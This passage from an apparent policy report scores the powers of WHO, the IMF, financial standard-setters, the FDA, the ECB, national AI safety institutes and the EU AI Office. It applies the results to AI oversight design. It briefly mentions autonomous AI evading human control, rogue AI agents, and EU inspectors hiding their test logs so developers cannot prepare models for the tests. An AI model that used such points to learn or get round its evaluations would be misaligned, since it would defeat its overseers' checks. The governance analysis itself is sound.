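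WHO scores 0.41 for rule making because its assembly decides by simple majority, which has rank 3, and its rules allow an opt-out, which gives them 0.5 for bindingness. ICAO scores higher, at 0.53, for its ordinary standards because a smaller council adopts them.

States must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event that could become an international emergency. WHO may also follow up news reports and other unofficial sources, but it must ask the state concerned to verify them. No other government votes on these requests, so autonomy is 1. Bindingness is 0.5 because the state prepares the answer itself, and monitoring scores 0.71.

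WHO has no right to enter a country to investigate an outbreak. Its international team reached Wuhan in January 2021, following long negotiations with China and more than a year after the first known cases of COVID-19. In June 2025, WHO's expert group on the origins of the virus reported that China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, or information about safety at Wuhan's laboratories.

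### Declaring an emergency

The WHO's Director-General alone decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the affected state and a committee of experts. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox, although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

A declaration allows the Director-General to recommend measures on travel, trade and treatment. Governments may ignore these recommendations, but a state that restricts international traffic more than WHO advises must explain its reasons to WHO. This duty to explain earns 0.5 for knowledge generation and a score of 0.71. States often neglect the duty. By 7 February 2020, a week after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency, 72 states had restricted travel, and only 23 of them had officially reported their restrictions.

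The regulations contain no penalties, but Article 7 of the Constitution lets the Assembly suspend a member's voting rights and services if the member fails to pay its dues or "in other exceptional circumstances". The Assembly used this article against apartheid South Africa in 1964, but appears never to have done so over a breach of the health regulations. Enforcement scores 0.33 if a breach counts as an exceptional circumstance and 0 if it does not.

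### The new rules and the US withdrawal

The Assembly amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They added a "pandemic emergency" as a higher level of alert, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025).

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) asserted that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. Four days earlier, a British minister had told Parliament that the Director-General's recommendations are non-binding and that no proposal in the negotiations would have let WHO impose such measures (UK Parliament's *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025)). The minister's account matches the regulations, which define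 these recommendations as non-binding advice. A few other countries also opted out (South Centre, 2025).

The amendments also created a committee of states to oversee how the regulations are carried out. It was due to meet for the first time on 31 August 2026, and its draft terms of reference describe an approach based on "collaboration and peer-learning". Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, object that the draft would weaken states' oversight of both the regulations and WHO's secretariat. The committee does not change the enforcement score because it is a forum for sharing good practice.

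The United States also left WHO itself on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice, although it had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025. WHO's scores stay the same because they measure its powers over members, but those powers no longer cover the United States, which had been WHO's largest government donor.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, did not yet bind any state in late 2026. It is a treaty under Article 19 of the Constitution, so states must ratify it, and they cannot do so until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. In May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks on the annex by a year (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*). In November members recommitted to finishing by May 2027 (WHO (2026), in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).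 Governments agreed more easily on a text without legal obligations. In October the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics with three votes against (Cullinan (2026), in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*).

As a proposed rule, the Pandemic Agreement would score 0.33, because treaties need a two-thirds vote of the Assembly (rank 2) and bind only states that ratify them. That is below the health regulations' 0.41, so WHO's rule-making score would not rise even if the agreement took effect.

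Both instruments score 0.5 for bindingness, even though a government that does nothing is bound by the regulations but not by the agreement. Designers of an AI treaty who expect many governments to be slow or distracted would gain far more from following the regulations' approach than the scores suggest.

### The IMF and countries that do not need a loan

Article IV of the IMF's Articles of Agreement requires members to supply economic data and consult the Fund about their policies, usually once a year. Staff visit the country and write a report, which the Executive Board discusses. The government does not have to follow the Fund's advice.

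Zürn and colleagues cite the IMF as having a right to on-site inspections. The adapted sheet is stricter and gives the Fund 0.5 for monitoring, because the member country prepares the data and staff cannot search a finance ministry. Autonomy is 1 because staff run the consultations, and the resulting score is 0.71.

The Fund has more leverage over borrowers. It pays out most loans in instalments, and the Board can withhold the next instalment if the borrower misses its targets. The targets often cover budget deficits, central bank reserves and changes to domestic law, which no international body could normally dictate. They bind only countries that accept them in return for a loan, so the Fund scores 0.5 for bindingness in rule making. For other countries, the Fund's views on economic policy are only advice and score 0.

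Argentina has dealt with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) both as a borrower and as a non-borrower. It repaid its entire debt to the IMF in January 2006 and then went about ten years without an Article IV consultation. In February 2013 the IMF's Executive Board censured it for publishing inaccurate figures on inflation and growth, the first time the IMF had censured a member. Argentina was not borrowing, so the IMF had no loan payments to withhold, and the Board did not lift the censure until late 2016, after a new government had corrected the data.

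In 2018 Argentina agreed a loan of about $57 billion, the largest in the Fund's history. It promised in return to eliminate its budget deficit, excluding interest payments, and to stop the central bank from expanding the money supply. The Fund had paid out about $44 billion when the programme stalled in 2019. But the Fund's authority is limited even over borrowers. A very large debtor can be hard to refuse, and the Board has repeatedly excused Argentina for missing targets under later loans.

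### Weighted votes and sanctions

A country's votes at the IMF depend mainly on the size of its financial contribution, known as its quota. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes. Changes to quotas or to the Articles of Agreement need 85%, so the United States can block them alone.

Article XII requires only a majority of the votes cast for most other decisions, which makes the Executive Board a governing body of rank 6. Zürn and colleagues give it rank 5, which would lower a score of 0.58 only to 0.53. Neither rank reflects how unequal the votes are, though the Board is highly autonomous from a small borrower and much less so from the United States. An earlier version of Hooghe and Marks's rival dataset ranked the IMF and the World Bank highest of 72 organizations on pooling, while the later version puts the IMF in the middle.

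Article XXVI sets out sanctions for a member that breaches its obligations:

1. The Fund can declare the member ineligible to borrow.
2. If the breach continues, members with 70% of the votes can suspend its voting rights, as they did with Zimbabwe in 2003 over unpaid debts.
3. Members with 85% of the votes can then expel it. The Fund moved to expel Czechoslovakia in 1954 for withholding information, and Czechoslovakia left the next year.

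These are lost benefits, so enforcement scores 0.58 for all members. Withholding a loan instalment also scores 0.58. Giving all members the same score is misleading, because losing the right to borrow can be ruinous for a country in crisis but barely affects one with ample reserves.

An AI body that relied on withholding benefits, such as access to computing power or shared research, would have the same weakness. It would have the most influence over countries that lack these resources and the least over the United States and China.

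### Standards without legal force

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009, coordinates financial regulation and identifies risks to the system. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism.

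All three decide by consensus, and their founding documents disclaim any legal force. They score 0 on every function. Neither international dataset includes scores for them. The Basel Committee meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), but the bank's published scores do not apply to the committee.

Their standards still have large effects. Each year, for example, the Financial Stability Board publishes a list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. The list has no legal force, but national regulators require the banks on it to hold extra capital.

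### How widely countries adopt Basel rules

In 2010 the Financial Stability Institute, a training body of the Bank for International Settlements and the Basel Committee, surveyed bank supervisors worldwide. It found that 112 countries had adopted or planned to adopt Basel II, the committee's second set of capital standards. The committee had members from only 27 jurisdictions at the time, so most of these countries had no vote on the rules.

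The survey shows how far the standards spread but probably overstates compliance. Supervisors reported on themselves, the survey counted plans as well as finished rules, and Basel II offered simple and advanced options, so a country could adopt only part of it.

The committee's own reviews are more demanding. Teams of experts from other members compare each jurisdiction's rules with the standard, clause by clause. In December 2014 one team judged the European Union "materially non-compliant" overall, the second-lowest of four grades. Of the 14 parts it examined, eight complied fully, four largely complied, and two failed, including the rules that let large banks use their own models to estimate credit risk. The committee could publish the grade but had no power to make the EU change its law.

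Delays are also common. The committee wanted members to apply the final part of Basel III from January 2023. The US agencies published their first proposal six months later and had not finalized it when the Trump administration took office in January 2025. Britain postponed its version until January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do.

Countries therefore adopt Basel rules widely but selectively. Many have their own reasons to do so, such as reassuring investors or helping their banks expand abroad. Under the definition used here, following a standard for those reasons is a response to influence or expertise, so only some of the 112 countries may have been deferring to the committee's authority.

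### What the grey list costs a country

The Financial Action Task Force sends assessors to examine each country's laws and how well they work. It places countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and agrees a reform plan with each. A separate "black list" names the few countries, including North Korea and Iran, against which it calls for stronger measures.

Most countries on the lists are not members of the task force and have no vote in it. For them, the task force works like a governing body that decides by unanimity (rank 4), so it has more autonomy from them than from its own members. The score is still 0 because listing is a form of publicity.

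The damage comes from banks elsewhere, which may check payments from a listed country more closely, charge more for them or stop handling them. Three studies have tried to measure it:

- Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, examined 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to select which other economic factors to control for. Grey-listing was associated with a fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP on average, of which foreign direct investment made up 3.0 percentage points.
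- Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used records from SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payment messages. The number of payments that grey-listed countries received fell by up to 10%, while the number they sent did not change.
- Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows*, studied the task force's blacklisting in a panel of 126 countries from 1996 to 2014. They found no general effect on cross-border bank flows.

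The studies measure different flows, lists and periods, so they do not directly contradict one another. None is an experiment, and the weak institutions that put a country on the list may also drive investors away. Controls can only partly separate that effect from the effect of being listed. The 7.6% figure is best read as evidence that the cost of listing can be large, not as a forecast for any one country.

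Governments act as if grey-listing matters. The Financial Action Task Force grey-listed South Africa in February 2023 and took it off the list in October 2025, after the country had completed all 22 items in its reform plan.

Some of the pressure comes from binding laws made by other bodies. The EU, for instance, draws heavily on the task force's lists when it decides which countries are high-risk, and then requires European banks to apply extra checks. A comparison should list that power in a row for the EU. An AI body that could only publish a list of unsafe developers would similarly need insurers, cloud providers or regulators willing to act on it.

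### Scores for the international bodies

The codes below are illustrative, like those for the IAEA and ICAO.

| Function | Power and legal text | Autonomy | Bindingness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WHO** | | | | |
| Agenda setting | Assembly must consider the Director-General's proposed amendments (Regulations, Art. 55) | 9/9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Rule making | Assembly adopts regulations, with an opt-out (Constitution, Arts. 21 and 22) | 3/9 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
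| Monitoring | States notify events and answer requests to verify reports (Regulations, Arts. 6 and 10) | 9/9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Enforcement | Assembly may suspend votes and services in exceptional circumstances (Constitution, Art. 7) | 2/9 | 0 or 0.5 | 0 or 0.33 |
| *Knowledge generation* | Director-General declares emergencies, and states must justify stricter measures (Regulations, Arts. 12 and 43) | 9/9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
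| **IMF** | | | | |
| Agenda setting | Managing Director prepares the Board's agenda (Rules and Regulations, Section C) | 9/9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Rule making: all members | Board gives policy advice (Articles, Art. IV) | 6/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule making: borrowers | Board sets loan conditions (Articles, Art. V) | 6/9 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Monitoring | Members supply data and consult staff (Articles, Arts. IV and VIII) | 9/9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
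| Enforcement | Board withholds loans or declares a member ineligible (Articles, Arts. V and XXVI) | 6/9 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| *Knowledge generation* | Board must discuss staff reports on each member (Articles, Art. IV) | 9/9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| **Basel Committee, Financial Stability Board and Financial Action Task Force** | | | | |
| All functions | Standards, reviews and lists without legal force (charters and mandate) | 1/9 over members | 0 | 0 |

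Zürn and colleagues ranked the IMF fourth for 2010, with a score of 0.54, and WHO tenth. On the sheet, the IMF scores higher than WHO on rule making for members that borrow from it, but lower for members that do not. An AI body modelled on the IMF would not get the same authority unless it also had something to lend.

### Regulators of medicines and banks

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA finds the drug safe and effective. Until 1962, a new drug could go on sale, usually after 60 days, unless the agency objected. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey began objecting to the sedative thalidomide in 1960, before doctors elsewhere linked it to severe birth defects, and her repeated objections kept it off the US market. Congress then changed the default so that a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it.

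The FDA can also inspect factories and withdraw approval, though it usually has to go to court to seize products or stop a company from operating. It scores 1 for bindingness on every function.

The FDA has less autonomy than its reputation suggests. The law gives most of the FDA's powers to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who exercises them through the agency's commissioner. In December 2011, Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled the agency's decision to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge reversed her decision in 2013, but the episode showed that a secretary could direct the agency on an individual product. The sheet therefore gives the FDA 1/3 for autonomy and an overall score of 0.58. A coder who considered such intervention too rare to count would give it 2/3 for autonomy and an overall score of 0.82, the same as the US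 nuclear and aviation regulators.

The ECB has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since November 2014. It now oversees more than 110 of them, which hold over 80% of the area's banking assets. It can inspect their offices, set extra capital requirements for each bank, impose fines of up to 10% of annual turnover and withdraw licences.

EU treaties forbid the ECB from taking instructions from governments. Its leaders have fixed terms, and it funds its supervisory work with fees from the banks it supervises. It therefore meets both tests for the top step of the national scale, which applies here because the ECB supervises firms.

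| Function | FDA (Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act) | ECB (Regulation 1024/2013) | Bindingness | FDA score | ECB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Can start making a rule itself (s. 701) | Can start making a rule itself (Art. 4) | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Rule making | Sets binding product rules (s. 701) | Sets binding rules on how it supervises (Art. 4) | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Monitoring | Inspects factories (s. 704) | Inspects banks (Art. 12) | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
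| Enforcement | Withdraws approval (s. 505) | Withdraws licences and imposes fines (Arts. 14 and 18) | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| *Knowledge generation* | Must find a drug safe and effective before approving it (s. 505) | Its assessment of a bank's risks sets extra capital requirements (Arts. 4 and 16) | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The ECB has much narrower rule-making power than the FDA, although it scores 1.00 for rule making and the FDA scores 0.58. The European Parliament and national governments write the EU's capital rules, and the ECB can add only the rules it needs to carry out its supervision.

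Those capital rules also bring Basel standards to European banks. The committee agrees a standard, the EU turns it into law with any changes it wants, and the ECB applies that law to each large bank. International standards on money laundering follow a similar path. In March 2018 the ECB withdrew the licence of Versobank, a small Estonian bank, at the request of Estonia's regulator, which had found serious breaches of anti-money-laundering rules.

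## Scoring the national AI safety institutes

The FDA can keep an untested drug off the US market, and the ECB can withdraw a bank's licence. No national AI safety institute has a comparable power over AI companies. On the adapted sheet, the British, American, German and South Korean institutes score 0 on every function, because none of them can compel a company to do anything. The four countries differ mainly in who else holds powers over AI developers and in what their lawmakers are considering. The codes below are illustrative.

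### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statutory basis. Its founding policy paper gave it three tasks: testing advanced models, doing research and sharing information. The same paper ruled out any role in determining regulation.

The institute scores 1/3 for autonomy because ministers can direct a unit inside government. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that Burnham's new government had disbanded the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute therefore lost its original department without any change in the law, which supports the score.

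There is no statute to quote, so most of the evidence in the table comes from the November 2026 report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

| Function | Text behind the code | Autonomy | Bindingness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Founding paper gives it no part in determining regulation | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule making | "AISI is not a regulator" | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
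| Monitoring | Its work depends on "voluntary cooperation" | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforcement | "Lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment" | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| *Knowledge generation* | No guarantee of action when its assessment differs from a company's | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Like AISI, the Basel Committee scores zero on every measure, but governments turn its standards into law and bank supervisors enforce them, while nobody in Britain has a duty to act on what AISI finds.

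Britain has regulators with some power over AI developers. Its data protection authority, for example, can demand documents from a company and fine it for misusing personal data. These powers belong in a row for the whole regulatory system, and they would do little against a model that could assist in a cyberattack.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Making the institute independent would have raised its autonomy to 2/3 but, without binding agreements, left every score at 0, because it would still have had no binding powers. If only the agreements had become binding, its monitoring score would have risen to 0.58 for the companies that had signed them. Both reforms together would have raised that score to 0.82, the same as the US nuclear and aviation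 regulators, but still only for those companies. Two years later, the committee found that the UK still "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety".

### Ten gaps and five functions

The committee's ten gaps are a list of missing protections, and some of them have nothing to do with the authority of an oversight body. Eight fit the functions on the sheet:

| Function | Gaps the committee identified |
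|---|---|
| Agenda setting | None |
| Rule making | No definition of acceptable harms and risks; weak controls on training and internal use; weak safeguards for irreversible release |
| Monitoring | No statutory access to models; no safety evidence before release; no mandatory incident reporting |
| Enforcement | No power to restrict or halt deployment |
| *Knowledge generation* | No independent verification of companies' safety claims |
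| Outside the sheet | Liability and redress; protection for whistleblowers |

"Irreversible release" mainly concerns open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. A regulator cannot recall those files the way it can ground an aircraft after a fault appears, so any safeguard has to work before publication.

The scoring sheet omits liability and whistleblower protection because neither gives an oversight body a power. Liability works through courts and the people who sue. Whistleblowers could still make monitoring more effective, since an employee may know about a dangerous test result that an inspector would not think to ask for.

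The sheet understates the three monitoring gaps because it keeps only the highest score for each function. A right to examine models would by itself give monitoring the full score for bindingness, even if the other two gaps stayed open. Mandatory incident reporting would then add nothing to the score, although examining a model before release reveals little about what happens when millions of people use it.

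The committee also does not clearly ask for AISI to have these powers. It wants decisions about acceptable risk to "rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with research institutions informing them. Under that model, the powers would raise the scores of ministers or a regulator, and AISI would remain an adviser.

### The clause in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's rules on protecting essential services from cyberattack. In a parliamentary debate published by Westminster Brief, a minister explained that the existing rules cover operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as some digital service providers.

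In autumn 2026 the government moved towards using the bill for AI. In September, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 12 October the government promised to look at how organizations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, and at the risk of autonomous systems evading human control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, though he had no legal power to stop them.

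The new clause followed a week later. Published accounts differ on how far it reaches:

- Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it broadly. The government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. If an energy company or data centre used a model, its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier.
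- Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October, apparently the same one, in narrower terms. It would help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

Smith's article is an opinion piece against the clause, so it may stress the widest possible use. The two accounts are compatible if the clause gives ministers a broad power that they plan to use narrowly. For coding, the accounts differ on whether the government can examine a developer's models or only require incident reports.

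| Function | AISI, with or without the clause | Ministers, broad reading | Ministers, incident reports only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rule making | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Enforcement | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| *Knowledge generation* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ministers score 0.58 for agenda setting and rule making because they could start the process of making binding regulations. Their autonomy score is 1/3 throughout. If the regulations gave the powers to a statutory regulator with a removable head, the scores of 0.58 would rise to 0.82. AISI's scores would still be 0, even if it carried out the tests for ministers or the regulator.

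The bill as introduced in November 2025 allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches. If the same penalties apply under the clause, they would matter to a leading developer. But the broad reading covers a developer only through its role in supplying an essential service. The clause might not cover a company that trained a dangerous model and used it internally without supplying any British hospital or power station.

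A backbench amendment from the MP Alex Sobel goes further on enforcement, where it would score 0.58. It would give ministers "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it in the first half of 2026 (UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). Its definition of an emergency starts from AI causing or worsening a compromise of a network or information system, so ministers could use the powers to contain damage, but apparently not to stop the release of a model that had failed a safety test.

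The government tabled its clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for scrutiny. All these scores describe a proposal, and even after a bill becomes law, a power that depends on secondary legislation binds nobody until ministers make the regulations.

Ministers have also given mixed signals about whether they want such a power. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that Britain could lose access to technology from overseas if it acted alone. His position fits the clause only if ministers want the power to order tests in particular cases without requiring them for every model.

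### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its current name in June 2025, he asked it to reach voluntary agreements with developers, test models for national security risks and help industry write voluntary standards. He also asked it to resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

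Lutnick changed the centre's name and mission by announcement, without a vote in Congress. Autonomy is therefore 1/3. Bindingness is 0 on all five functions:

- **Agenda setting:** no regulator has to consider its proposals.
- **Rule making:** its standards are voluntary. NIST took the same approach in October 2026, when it and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling rogue AI agents, all of them voluntary (Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).
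- **Monitoring:** it sees unreleased models only by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024.
- **Enforcement:** it cannot penalize a developer.
- **Knowledge generation:** its findings have no legal effect.

Open-weight models complicate the monitoring code. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could download and run without the company's permission. CAISI should not get a 1 for this, because anyone with enough computing power could have done the same. A literal coder might still award a 1, since the sheet gives full bindingness to a body that can examine models without consent. But CAISI had no special right to the models and could not have demanded DeepSeek's training records or an early look at its next release.

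A row for the whole US system would include state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The reporting duty scores 0.5 for bindingness, so California has closed a gap similar to one that the British committee still lists.

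### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, and none had become law. The publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

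The three proposals differ in what else they would add. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The table gives bindingness codes based on Transformer's account. The exact wording of each text could change several of them.

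| Function | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule making | 0: no binding federal standards | 0 or 1: depends on who sets the test for approval | 1: limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Monitoring | 0 to 1: depends on whether developers can refuse an evaluation | At least 0.5: developers must seek approval | 1: evaluators inside companies |
| Enforcement | 1: can block dangerous models | 1: can block dangerous models | 1: can block dangerous models |
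| *Knowledge generation* | 1: finding of danger can block a model | 1: no release without approval | 1: finding of danger can block a model |

A power with a bindingness of 1 would score 0.58 if the Commerce Secretary held it, as the health secretary does for the FDA, and 0.82 if the law gave it to the new regulator itself. After the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling, protected tenure would probably not raise the score above 0.82. Agenda setting would mostly follow rule making, since a US agency that can write rules can normally start the procedure itself.

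All three get a 1 for enforcement, but they differ in what happens when the regulator is slow to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could go on sale unless the government acted against it, which resembles US drug law before 1962. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, which resembles the law since then. An overstretched regulator would let dangerous models through under the FRONTIER Act and hold up safe ones under the MONITOR Act.

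The FRONTIER Act also provides a strong sanction but sets no binding federal standards. A developer could not check its model against a federal rulebook in advance, and the regulator would have to justify interventions case by case. Officials would have flexibility while the science of testing is immature, but companies and courts would have fewer rules to hold them to.

The SAFE AI Act draft would introduce powers to base evaluators inside AI companies and to limit the growth of capabilities. The first is close to how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. The second has a looser precedent in the FAA's refusal to let Boeing raise production of the 737 MAX, which limited the number of aircraft rather than their capabilities. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but this earns the regulator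 no points. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start and would score 0 until then.

CAISI would gain nothing from any of these proposals unless Congress or the department made it part of the new regulator.

### Germany and South Korea

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026), the institute started as a "virtual" body with staff from two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security covers security, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety.

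Its mandate is "purely non-regulatory", so it scores 0 on every function. It scores 1/3 on autonomy. Its scope is less settled, as the council's decision seems to focus on cybersecurity, while outside proposals would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the loss of human control over AI.

Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, partly for flexibility over pay, which could help it compete with AI companies for staff. The change would not necessarily increase its autonomy, because the owner of a German limited company can normally give its managers binding instructions. The company's articles would have to restrict that right before the institute could score above 1/3.

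South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 at a government-funded research institute. It has had a basis in statute since January 2026, when the AI Basic Act came into force. Article 12 of the act authorizes the science minister to operate the institute and lists research, evaluation methods and international cooperation among the institute's tasks, but gives it no power over companies. The institute therefore gets the same scores as the German one, with 1/3 for autonomy, 0 for bindingness and 0 overall.

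The same act gives substantial powers to the science ministry. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks and submit the results. Under Article 40, officials can enter a company's premises to investigate suspected violations and order the company to correct them. The ministry scores 0.58 for both monitoring and enforcement, as British ministers would under the broad reading of the cyber clause. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a large developer, so the power to order corrections matters more than the fine for defying an order.

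### Should the testers hold the powers?

German interest groups have argued for keeping the institute clearly separate from regulators, so that developers will trust it and cooperate (Pralle and colleagues). A company may hesitate to share an unfinished model or a worrying result with people who could use the information to fine it. Its lawyers would probably take over conversations that engineers now have with one another. The German design fits this argument poorly, since both agencies that host the institute are regulators.

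Aviation offers some support for the argument. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many distrusted an agency that could also suspend their licences. NASA took over the reporting system in 1976 and removes identifying details before it shares the reports. Because the FAA kept its power to inspect and punish, the example shows that a trusted voluntary channel can work alongside a strong regulator, but is much weaker evidence that such a channel can replace one.

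Voluntary access has also reportedly failed in practice. In May 2024 a parliamentary committee raised concern at suggestions that some developers had not let the British institute test their models before release, which was meant to be a major part of its work (Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*). A company can refuse when it is in a hurry or expects a bad result, which may be when testing matters most. An institute also has a reason to soften its criticism of a company if it needs that company's permission for future tests.

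Reynolds instead fears that foreign developers would keep their products out of Britain, whoever ran the tests. Smith reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures are weak evidence against mandatory testing. Britain had no such requirement, so something else must explain its 7%, and the EU's data protection and competition laws may explain some of the difference between the UK and the EU. The figures also measure when customers get a model, not whether a testing institute sees it before release.

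Much of the disagreement disappears if compulsory access and the power to punish go to different bodies. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, can enter sites, examine records and issue subpoenas, but it cannot ground an aircraft or write a safety rule. The transport secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days. On the sheet, it would score 0.82 for monitoring, 0.58 for agenda setting and knowledge generation, and 0 for rule making and enforcement.

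An AI institute with that profile could require access to a model while leaving penalties to another body. The comparison with accident investigators is limited because they arrive after a crash, when the need for access is obvious, while an AI institute would be asking for trade secrets before anything had gone wrong. Companies might also trust it less than an institute whose requests they can refuse.

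Separating testing from regulation requires a second body that can act on the findings. Germany has regulators that could do so, including the EU's AI Office. Britain has no regulator for advanced models, so keeping AISI free of powers leaves the country with testing alone for now.

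## Scoring the EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, which no national AI safety institute can do. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that developers' duties under the AI Act began a year earlier, but the Commission could not enforce them during that first year. The AI Office handles the cases, but the law assigns the decisions to the Commission, so on most functions the office scores 0.58 and the Commission 0.82.

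### What each article allows

The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Some provisions cover only models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm.

| Article | Power | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **91** | Demand documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance, or its scientific panel makes a substantiated request | Commission |
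| **92** | Evaluate a model | Information under Article 91 is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | AI Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board; the Commission requests access |
| **93** | Require compliance, risk reduction, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; risk reduction also requires an evaluation that raised serious concern | Commission |
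| **101** | Impose a fine | The developer broke the rules, or refused information, access or a required measure, intentionally or negligently | Commission |

Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is punishable on its own. The Commission therefore does not have to show that a model is dangerous before it fines a company for withholding documents. A company's lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

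Article 92 gives the Office its deepest access to a developer's systems. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, this access can include source code, the computers that host the model, and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Officials can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the officials did, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare its next model for them.

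None of the four articles lets officials search a company's offices, a power that South Korea's science ministry has. The Commission relies on the threat of a fine to make the company open its systems. This arrangement still receives the full score for monitoring because the company has no right to refuse.

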